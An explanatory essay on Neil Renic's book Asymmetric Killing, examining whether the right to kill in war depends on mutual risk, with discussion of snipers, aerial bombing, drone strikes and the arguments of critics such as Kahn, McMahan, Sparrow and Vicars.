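# Neil Renic's Asymmetric Killing: whether war without risk can still justify killing

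## The book, its question and the ideas it starts from

Neil Renic's *Asymmetric Killing: Risk Avoidance, Just War, and the Warrior Ethos* (2020) is a study of killing in war by people who run almost no risk of dying in it. It belongs to just war theory, which concerns when states may go to war and how they may fight. In war a soldier may kill an enemy soldier without committing murder, and one common explanation is that each side puts the other in danger. Renic asks how much of the right to kill depends on that danger, and whether fighting can become so one-sided that the right loses its basis. He argues that it can. Critics thought snipers and bomber crews dishonourable for killing from great safety, but the justification for killing still held. Renic argues that it no longer fully holds when the United States kills by drone in countries where it has no significant force on the ground.

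### From thesis to book

The book began as a doctoral thesis, *Justified killing in war and the dilemma of radical asymmetry*. Renic wrote it at the University of Queensland in Australia between 2015 and 2018, including twelve months as a visiting scholar at Oxford. According to IFSH, the Hamburg peace research institute where he worked from 2019 to 2022, he studied the moral right to kill in war and how far that right is challenged by some states' growing ability to kill at little or no physical risk to their own forces.

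He took the same problem to the *European Journal of International Relations*, which published his article *Justified killing in an age of radically asymmetric warfare* online in 2018 and in print in 2019 (volume 25, issue 2, pages 408 to 430). The University of Queensland's *Dr Neil Renic* page lists two companion pieces from about the same time. *A gardener's vision*, in the journal *Survival*, is about drones and the dehumanisation of violence. *UAVs and the End of Heroism?* (2019), in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, is about the drone operator's standing as a warrior. (UAV stands for unmanned aerial vehicle, the technical name for a drone.)

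The book brings these ideas together. The summary of its third chapter repeats whole clauses from the abstract of the heroism article, and Renic again raises dehumanisation, here as one of the consequences he fears from riskless war. He considers the fighter's honour alongside the right to kill, the subject of the 2018 article, and tests both against two older controversies, one over military sniping and the other over bombing by manned aircraft.

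Renic uses history to test a common argument about drones. People who see nothing very new in them often point out that earlier generations denounced one weapon after another as unfair and eventually accepted them all. If that precedent holds, the unease about drones will pass too. Renic complains that existing writers had failed to examine mutual risk "in a theoretically and historically rigorous way", and so could not tell whether it does hold. He looks for an assumption of mutual risk in the just war tradition and in the warrior ethos, the standards by which fighters judge who fights honourably. He then examines sniping up to the First World War, bombing up to the Kosovo campaign of 1999, and American drone strikes. He concludes that the precedent holds for honour but not for the justification for killing.

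### What soldiers may do to each other

Just war theorists traditionally separate the question of whether a state may go to war (*jus ad bellum*) from the question of how its forces may fight (*jus in bello*). Lichtenberg, in *How to judge soldiers whose cause is unjust*, calls this separation the independence thesis. It goes with the moral equality of combatants, the idea that soldiers on both sides have the same right to fight and kill, whichever side is in the wrong. On this view, a conscript in an invading army does no wrong by shooting at the defenders, so long as he follows the rules on how to fight, and they do no wrong by shooting at him. Lichtenberg accepted all this for years, then began to wonder whether the justice of a country's cause could make so little difference to what it may do.

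The case for moral equality between soldiers starts from their innocence. Kaempf sets it out in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, an earlier treatment of Renic's problem. Two soldiers facing each other have no personal quarrel. Neither started the war, and each is there because political leaders gave an order. But if both are innocent, it is hard to see why either may kill the other. Kaempf answers that the risk between them is mutual, so each kills in self-defence. The same reasoning explains why soldiers may not deliberately kill civilians or prisoners, who are unarmed and pose no threat.

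This answer is widely held but contentious, as Rebera and Wood (2025) note in *Virtues and Rules in War*, though Kaempf presents it as settled in both the just war tradition and international law. They point to rival views that ground the right to kill in liability, retribution or rights. ("Liability" here means that a person has lost, through what he is or does, the moral protection against killing that everyone starts with.) If only one school of thought relied on mutual risk, the loss of that risk would be a problem for that school alone, so Renic sets out to find the assumption of mutual risk in all three of the accounts he regards as dominant.

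Any explanation based on self-defence must also account for how far the licence to kill extends in practice. The legal scholar Gabriella Blum argues in *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers* (Blum 2010) that it extends too far. Under the laws of war as she describes them, everyone is either a civilian or a combatant, and that status determines what an enemy may do to them. An army may attack enemy soldiers while they sleep in barracks or retreat, and probably while they are on leave. It need not warn them first, offer them the chance to surrender or try to take them alive. The same rules apply to volunteers and conscripts. The one general limit protects soldiers who have been captured, have surrendered or are incapacitated by injury. In 1993 Bosnian Serb troops fired mortars at Bosnian soldiers who were playing football on an improvised neighbourhood pitch, and killed and wounded civilians who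 had come to watch. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found the commanders guilty of harming the civilians but found nothing unlawful in the attack on the players.

Philosophers usually discuss this through a gentler example, the naked soldier. In his 1929 memoir of the First World War, Robert Graves described having an enemy soldier in his sights but not wanting to shoot him because he was taking a bath. Michael Walzer discussed the story in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the starting point for most modern discussion of the subject. He collected five such cases; The Past's *War Classics*, a magazine article on the book, mentions men whom snipers spared while they were bathing, lighting a cigarette or basking in spring sunshine. Walzer understood the reluctance to shoot but still held that the bather is a legitimate target, a conclusion that, in Blum's reading, made him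 uncomfortable.

That verdict would be very hard to defend if self-defence were a matter between two individuals, because a man in a bath is no danger to the rifleman watching him. Blum proposes narrowing the licence to kill, so that soldiers who pose no real threat would be safe from direct attack and armies would have to capture or disable enemies rather than kill them wherever feasible. The traditional answer is to keep the licence and judge the threat by the soldier's army rather than by the soldier himself. Benbaji, defending the tradition in *A Defense of the Traditional War Convention*, grants that on this view war "collectivizes" morality, since people who threaten nobody themselves become liable to defensive killing. Renic builds on the traditional view. He agrees with Walzer that the bather is a permissible target, provided that the bather's army and the rifleman's army are a danger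 to each other.

### Individual and structural risk

Renic calls that danger structural reciprocal risk, meaning the threat that two armed forces pose to each other as wholes, whatever the danger to any one fighter at a given moment. Paul Vicars, a fellow of the US Air War College, explains it in full in *Reviewing Asymmetric Killing* (2021), a critical but careful review in The Strategy Bridge. He says structural risk explains why forces may attack a barracks or a supply convoy even if it poses no threat to the attackers, since it is part of an organisation that does.

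Renic defines radical asymmetry as war that one party wages with almost no physical risk to itself across the entire conflict zone. The last phrase is important because many soldiers have killed in perfect safety for an hour or a day. Comparing one target in three settings shows the difference.

Suppose a driver is taking a lorry full of mortar shells to his unit. He has no weapon within reach and doesn't know that anyone is watching him. In the first setting, a sniper hidden eight hundred metres away shoots him. The driver could not have harmed the sniper, who was in little danger from anyone at that moment. But the sniper's army is in the field, and the driver's unit would have fired the shells at it.

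In the second setting, an operator at an air base in Nevada kills the driver with a missile from a drone, while infantry from her own country holds a town twenty kilometres down the road. Nobody in the driver's army can hurt her at any point in the war. She is far safer than the sniper, who has to get back to his lines and sleeps within range of enemy guns. But the shells were still going to land on her side's soldiers, and the two armies still threaten each other.

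In the third setting, the operator, the drone and the lorry are the same, but her country has no infantry or other troops anywhere in the theatre. Neither the shells nor anything else the driver's side owns could reach anyone in her armed forces. His organisation may be plotting to murder civilians in her country, which would be a reason to stop it, but a threat to civilians is different from two armed forces endangering each other. Structural reciprocal risk, which was present in the other two settings, is missing here.

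The comparison shows that Renic's moral argument has little to do with the safety of the person who pulls the trigger. The operator in the first drone strike faces almost none of the sniper's danger, yet Renic sees no threat to the justification for killing. He begins to object at the second drone strike, although its operator is exactly as safe as the first. He does not object to drones as such. Rebera and Wood point out that some drone crews are in serious danger. American units flying from forward bases in Afghanistan could come under mortar fire, and Ukrainian pilots work so near the front that they are at almost constant risk of death. Renic therefore uses a narrower term, UAV-exclusive violence, for killing by drone where the attacker has no significant ground force in the theatre, as in the American strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia.

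"Near-complete" and "significant" are matters of degree, so the boundary is hard to fix. By Kaempf's count, the United States had 214 CIA operatives and special forces soldiers on the ground when the Taliban government in Afghanistan collapsed in November 2001, and the definition alone does not settle whether they were enough to keep the risk mutual. Kaempf uses nearly the same test as Renic and also judges mutual risk at the level of the whole conflict, but the two disagree about which wars fail it. Kaempf accepts a moderate imbalance, since armies have hardly ever been evenly matched and each naturally looks for an advantage. But he thinks American warfare began to move away from reciprocity as early as the Gulf War of 1991, and he treats the Kosovo campaign, in which no American died in combat, as the culmination of the trend. Renic considers the controversy over manned bombing resolved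 and draws the line later.

### Ethical and moral judgement

Renic distinguishes between "ethical" and "moral" judgements. As Vicars notes in The Strategy Bridge, an ethical judgement in Renic's sense is about the fighter's own character and standing, judged by the warrior ethos. A moral judgement is about what one may do to other people, judged by the standards of the just war tradition. A fighter can meet either standard without meeting the other. A soldier who storms a trench under fire and then shoots a prisoner has shown courage but has wronged the prisoner. A drone crew may be disciplined, sober and scrupulous about its orders, but whether the man it kills was liable to attack is a separate question.

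Renic reaches different ethical and moral judgements about drones. Ethically, he expects them to become accepted, as the sniper's rifle and the bomber did. Exposure to danger was once the "principal basis" of the warrior's ethical right to kill, in a phrase of his that Rebera and Wood quote, but fighters have come to value restraint and professionalism more, and a drone crew can have both. Morally, he finds that UAV-exclusive violence undermines the justifications its users rely on.

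That second verdict is a claim about coherence. In a passage Vicars quotes, Renic writes that radical asymmetry may "destabilize the very premise upon which these moral rules rest". If he is right, the attacker can no longer justify a killing merely by pointing to the victim's status as an enemy combatant. It does not follow that every such strike is murder, since a particular killing might have another defence, like the one police officers give when they shoot to save a life. The legal permission to kill, however, as Blum describes it, depends on status, whatever the attacker's own risk. In his final chapter, Renic discusses a widening gap between what is morally justifiable on the battlefield and what is legally permissible.

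Rebera and Wood observe that Renic bases his argument against certain drone strikes on just war theory, not on the warrior ethos. His argument therefore differs from the charge, familiar from public debate about drones, that remote killing is cowardly. They also find his history of the ethos largely descriptive, because he records how fighters' standards changed without saying whether they changed for the better. His argument gives little support to people who despise drone operators, and defending the operators' professionalism does not answer it.

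## The warrior ethos and the acceptance of snipers and bomber crews

Renic expects drone crews to gain acceptance because earlier fighters who killed from safety did. His history of the warrior ethos begins with Greek and Roman warfare and continues through medieval chivalry. Throughout, he finds that exposure to danger was a key part of what made killing honourable. A Greek hoplite, a heavy infantryman with shield and spear, had to stand within reach of the men he was trying to kill, and some Greeks despised archers because they did not have to. In the *Iliad*, when Paris hits Diomedes in the foot with an arrow, Diomedes mocks him as a mere archer and calls the arrow the blunt weapon of a worthless man.

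The crossbow drew similar contempt. Rebera and Wood relate that Pope Urban II tried to ban it in 1096. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council condemned the "murderous art of crossbowmen and archers, which is hateful to God", but armies went on using the crossbow. Sparrow (2013), in *War without virtue?*, a chapter on drones and military character, mentions a secular motive for opposing it, which was that it let peasants kill armoured knights.

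Danger remained part of the warrior ethos, but Renic finds that other qualities, which he calls combat responsibility, came to matter more. These include professionalism, obedience to the explicit rules of war and, in words that Rebera and Wood quote, "an expectation of restrained, humane, and professional conduct among fighters". By this standard, a gunner who never sees the enemy may be a better soldier than a brave man who loots. Renic traces the change up to "post-heroic" war, in which rich countries are very reluctant to lose their own soldiers. He thinks it also explains why outcries over new weapons die down, since soldiers whose weapons violate the older standard regain respect by meeting the newer one.

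### Sniping

A sniper shoots a chosen person from a hidden position, usually before the victim knows that anyone is there. Renic traces the practice from early ranged weapons to the sharpshooters of the First World War. Critics of sniping had some grounds for objecting by the chivalric standard, because the sniper hid from his victim and gave him no chance to fight back.

Some soldiers have themselves hesitated to kill an easy target. In *Battlefield Mercy* (2019), an article about soldiers who spare enemies they could lawfully kill, Renic retells the story of Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant in the First World War. Lussu and his corporal crept out at night to where they could fire on the Austrians. Lussu was about to kill a young officer when the man lit a cigarette. Lussu suddenly wanted one too, and he didn't shoot, though he later admitted, "I knew it was my duty to fire".

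That admission helps explain why sniping hurt the sniper's honour but posed little challenge to just war theory. Lussu's mercy was supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. No rule protected the Austrian officer, and Lussu had an obligation as well as a right to kill him. Renic points out that American military law still allows the death penalty for a combatant who wilfully fails to do his utmost to engage enemy troops. The officer also belonged to an army that was endangering Lussu's, so structural reciprocal risk was present however safe Lussu was that night.

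Yvonne Chiu, a scholar at the US Naval War College, is less sympathetic to the reluctant shooters. Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, reports her view that they make a category mistake, because war does not have to give combatants an equal chance. She sees war as a test of competence, in which a soldier who offers an easy target has either shown too little competence or underrated the enemy's. Olsthoorn adds that sparing such soldiers may prolong a war and increase the harm it does. Chiu's judgment is harsh on a soldier who was only smoking, but it agrees with Renic's about what the rules permit.

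Snipers became respectable partly because modern armies needed them. The Western Front Association's *Caught in the Crossfire* describes how Canadian snipers worked during offensives, from before zero hour until the infantry had consolidated its new line. Many of the best rarely went "over the top", but they helped the men who did. Usefulness explains why armies kept snipers but not why anyone should think well of them, since armies also found poison gas useful. Renic explains the rest through combat responsibility. A sniper can show as much discipline and restraint as a soldier in the line, and as those qualities came to matter more, fighting from hiding counted less against him.

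### Bombing

Bombing from the air raised a more serious complaint, because so many of its early victims were civilians. Renic begins his account in the nineteenth century, the period of military balloons, and distinguishes ethical from moral opposition. The ethical complaint resembled the one against snipers. The moral complaint was new. People in a city street threatened nobody, so the reasoning that lets soldiers kill each other could not justify killing them. This complaint applied whether or not the attacker was safe. Olsthoorn notes that British bomber crews over Germany in the Second World War knew they had only a slim chance of surviving a tour of duty, but their courage did not make the people below them legitimate targets.

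Governments had tried to limit bombing between the wars. Banta (2018), in *"The Sort of War They Deserve"?*, describes the Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which jurists, military experts and diplomats from six countries drew up in 1923. The rules would have allowed attacks on munitions factories and their workers, and on towns close to the front, but they condemned any attack that required indiscriminate bombardment of civilians. They never came close to ratification. Many of the fiercest critics of bombing wanted to abolish war rather than regulate it. On the other side, Giulio Douhet, an Italian theorist of air power, argued in 1921 that armies had spared civilians only because they couldn't reach them, and that bombing cities would be more humane than the wars of the past. Banta thinks both camps wrongly assumed that what aircraft could do determined how people would use them.

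Strategic bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the Second World War, and states did not codify restrictions on aerial targeting until the late 1970s. This history fits Renic's idea of an adapting ethos less well than sniping does. Combat responsibility combines professionalism with restraint, but an airman could be professional without being restrained. Banta recounts how the case for bombing civilians entered official doctrine in Britain and the United States, so an airman could burn down a city while following doctrine with great skill and discipline.

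By the 1990s the argument had moved to the killing of soldiers. In February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, Western forces spent ten hours bombarding Iraqi troops retreating from Kuwait on what became known as the Highway of Death. Renic puts the deaths at four hundred Iraqi fighters and none from the coalition. Most observers accepted that the attack was legal, but many found it excessive. Renic contrasts it with how British army helicopter pilots acted in the same war, when they circled over Iraqi tanks to let the crews escape before the tanks were destroyed. "We had total superiority, but we didn't use it," one of them said. Renic thinks the pilots' mercy deserves praise, though they did not owe the Iraqis a warning.

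NATO fought its entire 1999 campaign against Yugoslavia in similar safety. It bombed the country for 78 days from 24 March to stop the abuse of civilians in the province of Kosovo, and lost nobody in combat. Most of its aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet (about 4,600 metres) on combat missions to reduce the danger to their crews, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Olsthoorn puts the civilian dead at about 500 and the share of "smart" bombs and missiles at about 35 per cent. The title of the Carnegie Council's *Willing to Kill But Not to Die?* sums up the charge that Americans would kill as long as nobody could retaliate.

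Critics of the campaign also suspected that keeping the crews safe led to civilian deaths. Senator John McCain, who had been a fighter pilot in Vietnam, questioned the morality of bombing from such a height. *Precision Aerospace Power, Discrimination, and the Future of War*, an essay published by the Royal Air Force, defends the airmen, arguing that in the vast majority of cases they flew at the best altitude for accuracy. The military ethicist Martin Cook, whom Olsthoorn quotes, thought that flying lower would have made the bombing even more precise. The height may have been right for most missions but wrong for some, and those exceptions would matter a good deal. In Walzer's version of the rule on unintended civilian deaths, as Olsthoorn explains it, soldiers must try to spare civilians even at some risk to themselves. On that view, a fighter may still have to accept danger, but to protect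 civilians rather than to prove his own worth.

Renic nevertheless thinks that the controversy over manned bombing was gradually resolved. The crews over Yugoslavia were much safer than the people they bombed, but flying low was dangerous enough that their commanders kept them high. Crews could also claim combat responsibility, since the campaign observed real limits. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that alliance leaders at first ruled out whole categories of targets, including everything in downtown Belgrade, for fear of killing civilians. The politicians who imposed that restraint deserve some of the credit for it, and several of them faced voters who disliked the war.

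### Drone crews and the martial virtues

In *UAVs and the End of Heroism?* Renic uses this history to ask whether drone operators can still count as warriors. If soldiers now earn respect through restraint and professionalism, distance does not disqualify drone operators and may even help them. Olsthoorn points out that a drone can fly lower and slower than a manned aircraft and send back detailed pictures. Its crew, far from the battlefield, may also feel less frustration, peer pressure or desire for revenge. Much like Renic, he concludes that restraint in using violence defines soldiers more than their acceptance of risk does. Vicars, in The Strategy Bridge, reads Renic as saying that drone operators are already being accepted, if slowly.

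Acceptance of killing without risk has gone further inside the armed forces than outside them. After watching a demonstration of a gun with a range of over 200 miles, the American admiral Roughead said that he never wanted to "see a Sailor or a Marine in a fair fight". Olsthoorn thinks this attitude is widespread in the military, while many civilians still expect soldiers to run risks. He also cites journalists who found that people in the parts of Pakistan where drones had killed many Taliban leaders considered them dishonourable and cowardly weapons.

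Sparrow doubts that good conduct is enough to make a good warrior. He regards a virtue as a settled character trait that people maintain by exercising it, and operators thousands of kilometres from the enemy rarely exercise the traits that armies have prized. They don't need physical courage, because the enemy can't hurt them. Deciding to kill may take moral courage, but surgeons and ambulance drivers also make life-and-death decisions, so he doesn't consider that courage distinctively martial. Loyalty means a willingness to bear risks and make sacrifices for others. Operators work with comrades but don't fight alongside them, whereas even the crew of a B-52 beyond the reach of air defences depends on other people's diligence to stay alive.

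Sparrow concedes that operators may obey the rules of war better than soldiers under fire, since they have less reason to be frightened or angry. But people who face fewer temptations have less reason to develop a sense of honour, and an operator might behave impeccably without having an honourable character. Honour also depends on the opinion of others, and operators never meet the enemies and local civilians whose respect might confirm it. Sparrow finds the widespread feeling that remote killing is dishonourable "remarkably hard to unpack", but he suspects it reflects a worry about the long run. As long as fighting takes courage, people will fight only for causes they think worth the danger, and without that check there might be more wars.

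Sparrow questions whether operators can see enough of a particular person on a screen to feel the compassion that mercy requires. An operator who carries out a group's decisions may also have no power to spare anyone. Sparrow fears that wars will still require soldiers on the ground, and that armies used to remote killing will lack the old virtues when they need them. He doesn't conclude that armies should give up drones, and he grants that it would be odd to refuse a weapon that saves lives just because it leaves soldiers with less need of virtue.

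Rebera and Wood think Renic exaggerates the loss. They argue that courage was never only about bodily danger, citing Norman Dixon, a psychologist and Second World War veteran who held that most men dread disgrace more than death or injury. Armies already teach loyalty to things as abstract as a regiment or a constitution, so loyalty need not be limited to the people fighting alongside them. They also argue that nobody gains honour by letting fleeing soldiers go, because soldiers who can't shoot back while running away can do so once they have regrouped. The same reasoning would defend the attack on the Highway of Death. It is harder to apply where the attacker has no troops in the country, because the fleeing soldiers would have no opposing army to regroup against.

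Their reply on mercy draws on the war in Ukraine. In 2023 Ukrainian drones hunted a Russian draftee, Ruslan Anitin, up and down his trench until he came out, raised his hands and pleaded for his life. The pilots feared a trick but hesitated to strike. Officers of Ukraine's 92nd Mechanized Brigade ordered his capture, and the Ukrainians guided him to their positions and took him prisoner. The pilot who had first made contact with him said, "I still felt sorry for him."

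The pilot's remark is good evidence that operators can feel compassion for someone they see only by video, and the need to consult superiors did not prevent a merciful outcome. The case shows less about the effects of safety, because Sparrow is writing about operators on another continent, while Ukrainian pilots work close to the front. Sparing Anitin also may not have been mercy in the strict sense. Renic holds that soldiers have a duty not to kill an enemy who has surrendered, and that mercy is restraint beyond that duty. If Anitin's raised hands counted as a surrender, the pilots were obliged to spare him, but if they had good reason to fear a trap, sparing him was mercy.

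Rebera and Wood do not dispute Renic's history of the ethos, but they object to using it to argue that rules should replace virtues as the main guide for soldiers who fight remotely. The military ethicist Schulzke argued in 2016 that rules make soldiers' conduct more uniform and easier to check, and that remote operators have time to apply them because waiting puts them at no risk. Renic's account seems to support this view, because combat responsibility includes obeying explicit rules. But his history is descriptive, and a decline in physical courage does not settle how much the other virtues should count. Rules also need interpreting, which takes judgement. Rebera and Wood add that a soldier has reason to suspect a rule that gives a very clear answer when a virtuous person would be unsure what to do.

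Renic can accept most of this, because a prediction that fighters will come to respect drone crews can be true even if the crews don't deserve it. According to Rebera and Wood, whether the crews deserve respect depends on how well they deliberate. Soldiers who are safe, rested and have time to think have fewer excuses for a bad decision than soldiers under fire, so their superiors and the public should judge their mistakes more severely.

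## Does the right to kill in war depend on mutual risk?

In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare*, written when armed drones were still new, the American legal scholar Paul Kahn (2002) argued that soldiers can become too safe to have a right to kill. The traditional justification for combat assumes that each side puts the other at risk, and Kahn thought American military policy was making that assumption harder to maintain. Without mutual risk, he argued, warfare must become policing, which needs different rules of engagement and institutions to control the decision to use force. Soldiers may shoot people for being enemies, whereas police officers have to establish what a particular person has done, and arrest him if they can.

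Rebera and Wood explain why this is a paradox. Armies put enormous effort into hurting the enemy while staying safe. If an army has the right to kill only because its own soldiers are in danger, an army that made its soldiers completely safe would lose that right. Armies would therefore be working toward conditions that make their own killing wrong. Rebera and Wood think there are good grounds for rejecting such a strong conclusion, though they accept that extreme safety may seem to undermine the legitimacy of violence in war.

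Kaempf largely follows Kahn and adds some history. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British army with Maxim machine guns killed about 11,000 Sudanese and lost 48 men. Just war theorists of the time saw no moral problem with this, because Europeans did not apply their rules of war to people they classed as savages. Kaempf thinks the problem arose only once the rules covered everyone and the United States began trying to follow them. An army can now respect every limit on targeting and still lack the justification for killing that he thinks those limits presuppose. He suggests that the United States could expose its troops to more risk, use weapons that don't kill, or act like a police force and put arrest first. He doubts that American leaders will choose more risk, and he leaves open how much would be enough.

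### From individual to structural risk

Kahn's argument has a weakness if it requires the killer and the person killed to endanger each other. A sniper who shoots a man in his bath would then be a murderer, and so would a gun crew firing from beyond the range of the enemy's artillery. Renic's structural test avoids this result because it applies to the conflict as a whole. Kaempf also considers the whole conflict, but he still writes of individual warriors killing in self-defence.

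Kaempf's own figures show why the wider level matters. The United States lost 139 soldiers in Iraq from the start of the invasion in March 2003 to President Bush's victory speech on 1 May, only 31 of them in combat, and Kaempf describes the risk as virtually nil. By August 2012 the American death toll in Iraq had reached 4,422. Troops on the ground were vulnerable throughout, even during the first six weeks, when the enemy rarely managed to hurt them.

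With the test at that level, Renic's moral argument runs as follows:

1. The licence to kill enemy combatants because they are combatants presupposes structural reciprocal risk.
2. UAV-exclusive violence removes structural reciprocal risk.
3. So the licence loses its coherence where a state relies on UAV-exclusive violence.

Renic's conclusion is milder than Kahn's, since he says only that radical asymmetry makes otherwise unproblematic killings morally ambiguous. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the first premise. Renic argues that all three leading accounts of just war rely on it, so a defender of drone strikes can't avoid it by changing theories.

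### Three accounts of the right to kill

Conventionalists such as Walzer hold that combatants may kill each other because they belong to classes that threaten each other. Seth Lazar explains in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (2010) that, for Walzer, people lose the protection of their right to life when they threaten the lives of others. Soldiers can therefore judge in advance, by uniform, whom they may attack. According to Vicars, Renic replies that radical asymmetry puts this judgement in doubt. If no enemy fighter can endanger anyone in the attacking force, belonging to the enemy force no longer shows that a person is a threat to it.

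An example from *The Ethics of Killing in War* (McMahan 2004) challenges this reasoning. A country launches a surprise attack on an army that stays at home, has equipment only for defence and has no plans for war. Conventionalists usually say that the invading soldiers do no wrong by killing these troops, even though the troops were threatening nobody. One could count the troops as threats because they would fight if attacked, but so would many civilians, and the distinction between soldiers and civilians would disappear. McMahan uses the case against conventionalism in general, but it also creates a problem for Renic. If conventionalists already allow soldiers to kill people who threaten nobody, the permission to kill was unsound before drones were used.

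A defender of Renic could reply that an army caught by surprise may be shooting back within hours. Structural risk therefore arises almost as soon as the war begins, whereas fighters targeted by a drone campaign never get the chance to impose any. This seems right, but it does not explain what entitles the invaders to kill during those first hours.

Revisionists reject the idea that danger on both sides gives both sides a right to kill. McMahan borrows Walzer's example of a bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for a gun. The robber can't plead self-defence, since he had no right to rob the bank. Walzer thinks soldiers are different because their governments coerce them, deceive them and tell them that fighting is their duty. McMahan answers that this may excuse a soldier in an unjust war from blame or punishment, but it doesn't make it permissible for him to kill.

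On McMahan's account, people become liable to attack by being morally responsible for an unjust threat. A person can be responsible without being blameworthy, so even a deceived conscript usually qualifies. Soldiers who are asleep or far behind the lines also qualify, because they take part in a continuing attack with many coordinated phases. So in practice, revisionists and conventionalists agree about most of the people a country fighting a just war may kill. Renic argues that revisionists reach this result by assuming structural reciprocal risk, and that without it fewer fighters can be presumed responsible enough to be liable. His case is most persuasive for someone like a guard at the compound of an armed group that can't reach the attacker's forces. The attacker can infer little from the guard's membership of the group about what threat, if any, the guard has helped to create.

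But the threshold is a problem for revisionists even when both armies are in great danger. McMahan admits that responsibility comes in degrees, and that many voters and perhaps all taxpayers bear some of it for an unjust war. This creates the dilemma in Lazar's title. If a little responsibility is enough for liability, many civilians become targets, and if it takes a lot, many soldiers are not liable. An army cook who joined under threat of prison raises the same doubt as the guard, no matter how many soldiers are dying on both sides. Mutual risk may make it easier to presume that fighters are responsible, but its absence is not the reason to doubt their responsibility.

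Contractarians hold that the rules of war bind both sides because both have reason to accept them. Benbaji defends the traditional rules on this basis. Neither side wants total war, so each accepts that the enemy may attack its soldiers in return for the same permission and the safety of its civilians. Renic calls radical asymmetry a "one-sided bargain" because the weaker side still exposes its fighters to attack but has no enemy soldiers within reach to attack in return.

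Even if the rules of war are a bad bargain in one respect, the weaker side might accept them just because they forbid its enemy to bomb villages or kill prisoners. Governments also agree to rules before they know which wars they will fight, and a country that is weak in one war may be strong in another. That second reason applies less to an armed group in Yemen, which is unlikely ever to fly drones over the United States. If a group rejects the bargain by murdering civilians, it may lose any right to complain about the terms, but its attacker can't appeal to the bargain either. The attacker then has to find another justification for killing the group's members, which is close to what Renic wanted to show.

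### Defending other people

The most serious difficulty for Renic is that people may kill to protect others while in no danger themselves. McMahan's account covers the defence of others as well as self-defence, and he illustrates its basis with a hypothetical case. A villain drugs a woman and implants a device in her brain that forces her to hunt you down. By the time she finds you, the villain is bedridden, dependent on a respirator and unable to call her off. You can either shoot her or escape in his car, which will run only if you take the battery that powers the respirator. McMahan thinks that if you must kill one of them, it should be the villain, because he is responsible for the fact that someone has to die, even though he no longer poses a threat.

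The permission would seem just as strong if a passer-by took the battery to save you. Somebody innocent has to be in danger, but not necessarily the person who kills or anyone fighting alongside them.

Renic's structural test itself relies on the defence of others. The operator in Nevada who destroys a lorry full of shells is defending her country's infantry rather than herself, yet on Renic's view she is still justified. If danger to soldiers thousands of kilometres away can justify her attack, Renic needs to explain why danger to civilians can't.

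The Kosovo campaign makes the question pressing because its purpose was to protect civilians. If NATO had flown only drones, from bases that Yugoslav forces could not reach, there would have been no structural reciprocal risk. Yet it is hard to believe that this would have made it wrong to attack soldiers who were burning a village. The danger to the villagers would have been reason enough to stop the soldiers, even if the drone operators faced no risk.

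A defender of Renic could accept this and still hold that it gives a narrower permission to kill than ordinary war does. Rescuing villagers justifies killing the soldiers who are attacking them, and probably those who are supplying the attack. It does not obviously justify killing a clerk asleep in a barracks three hundred kilometres away because he wears the same uniform. Soldiers in an ordinary war may kill the clerk without showing that he is connected to a particular danger, but a rescuer would have to show that connection. On this reading, which goes beyond Renic's own argument, a threat to civilians can justify many drone strikes without restoring the general permission to kill people simply because they are combatants.

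McMahan could still count the clerk as a participant in a continuing attack if the army as a whole were carrying out the abuses, just as he counts sleeping soldiers in other unjust wars. How far the permission to kill extends would depend on how the threat to civilians was organised, not on the danger to the attacker's forces. Renic's premise that the licence to kill presupposes structural reciprocal risk therefore looks false as a claim about revisionism. He is left with the weaker claim that when a group's fighters can't reach the attacking forces, the attacker has to say whom they do threaten, which may be hard in the case of many low-ranking members.

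McMahan also gives safe attackers a reason for restraint that does not depend on mutual risk. He thinks that in the 1991 Gulf War the coalition could use whatever force it needed against the Republican Guard, an elite force of well-paid volunteers. Iraqi conscripts were less responsible for the threat they posed, because the regime had driven them into the desert by threatening them and their families. Coalition soldiers may therefore have had a duty to accept greater risks to harm fewer of them. If soldiers in danger should take extra risks for the sake of reluctant enemies, a drone crew that can hold its fire at no risk to itself has less excuse for refusing. But Rebera and Wood point out that passing up a strike may endanger allied troops or civilians, especially if the chance is unlikely to come again.

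### Needless risk and the charge of nostalgia

Vicars contrasts Renic with the philosopher Bradley Strawser, who argues that drones help leaders avoid unnecessary risks and are therefore morally obligatory. Strawser thinks commanders should not endanger their troops when they can achieve a justified aim just as well without doing so. If a robot can defuse a bomb as reliably as a soldier can, it is wrong to send the soldier. The same principle seems to require drones wherever they work as well as manned aircraft.

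Strawser's argument is a strong reply to anyone who wants pilots to face danger for its own sake, and it counts against Kaempf's suggestion that the United States should accept more risk. It is less effective against Renic, because Strawser's duty is to protect people who are doing something justified, and Renic is asking whether the killing is justified. A commander might have a duty to keep the crew safe during a permissible strike but would still have no right to order an impermissible one.

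Other critics suspect that people who worry about riskless war are nostalgic for chivalry and want a fair fight. Renic can answer that he separates ethical from moral judgement. He considers the tension with the warrior ethos "more resolvable" and rests his case on just war theory.

The charge of nostalgia can still be made in another way, however. McMahan points out that if only threatening soldiers are legitimate targets, an aggressor might make its attack permissible by warning its victims in time for them to mobilise. He writes that this would support the complaint that just war theory is only "a quaint chivalric code". Renic's test has a similarly odd result, since a state conducting a drone campaign could regain the right to kill by landing infantry within range of its targets. Those people would be no more responsible for anything than before, and more people would probably die.

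Renic might reply that danger doesn't count when a state creates it on purpose. A man who provokes a fight so that he can shoot his opponent has a poor claim to self-defence, and the same could be true of a government that used its infantry as bait. But governments also choose to send troops abroad in ordinary wars, and Renic accepts that their presence there helps make the risk mutual. He would need to explain why the government's reason for sending them should affect whether enemy fighters are liable to attack.

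### War, policing and the rules

Vicars objects to the inference that the rules of war become incoherent when risk is missing. Renic holds that the norms of war not only forbid actions but also give them meaning, by "defining the structure in which such action is intelligible". Vicars thinks this confuses what makes an activity war with the moral rules that limit it. A chess tournament is a rough comparison. The rules for moving the pieces help to define chess, while a ban on talking only limits how people behave as they play. If someone throws the pieces across the room, they are no longer playing chess, but the ban on talking makes as much sense as before.

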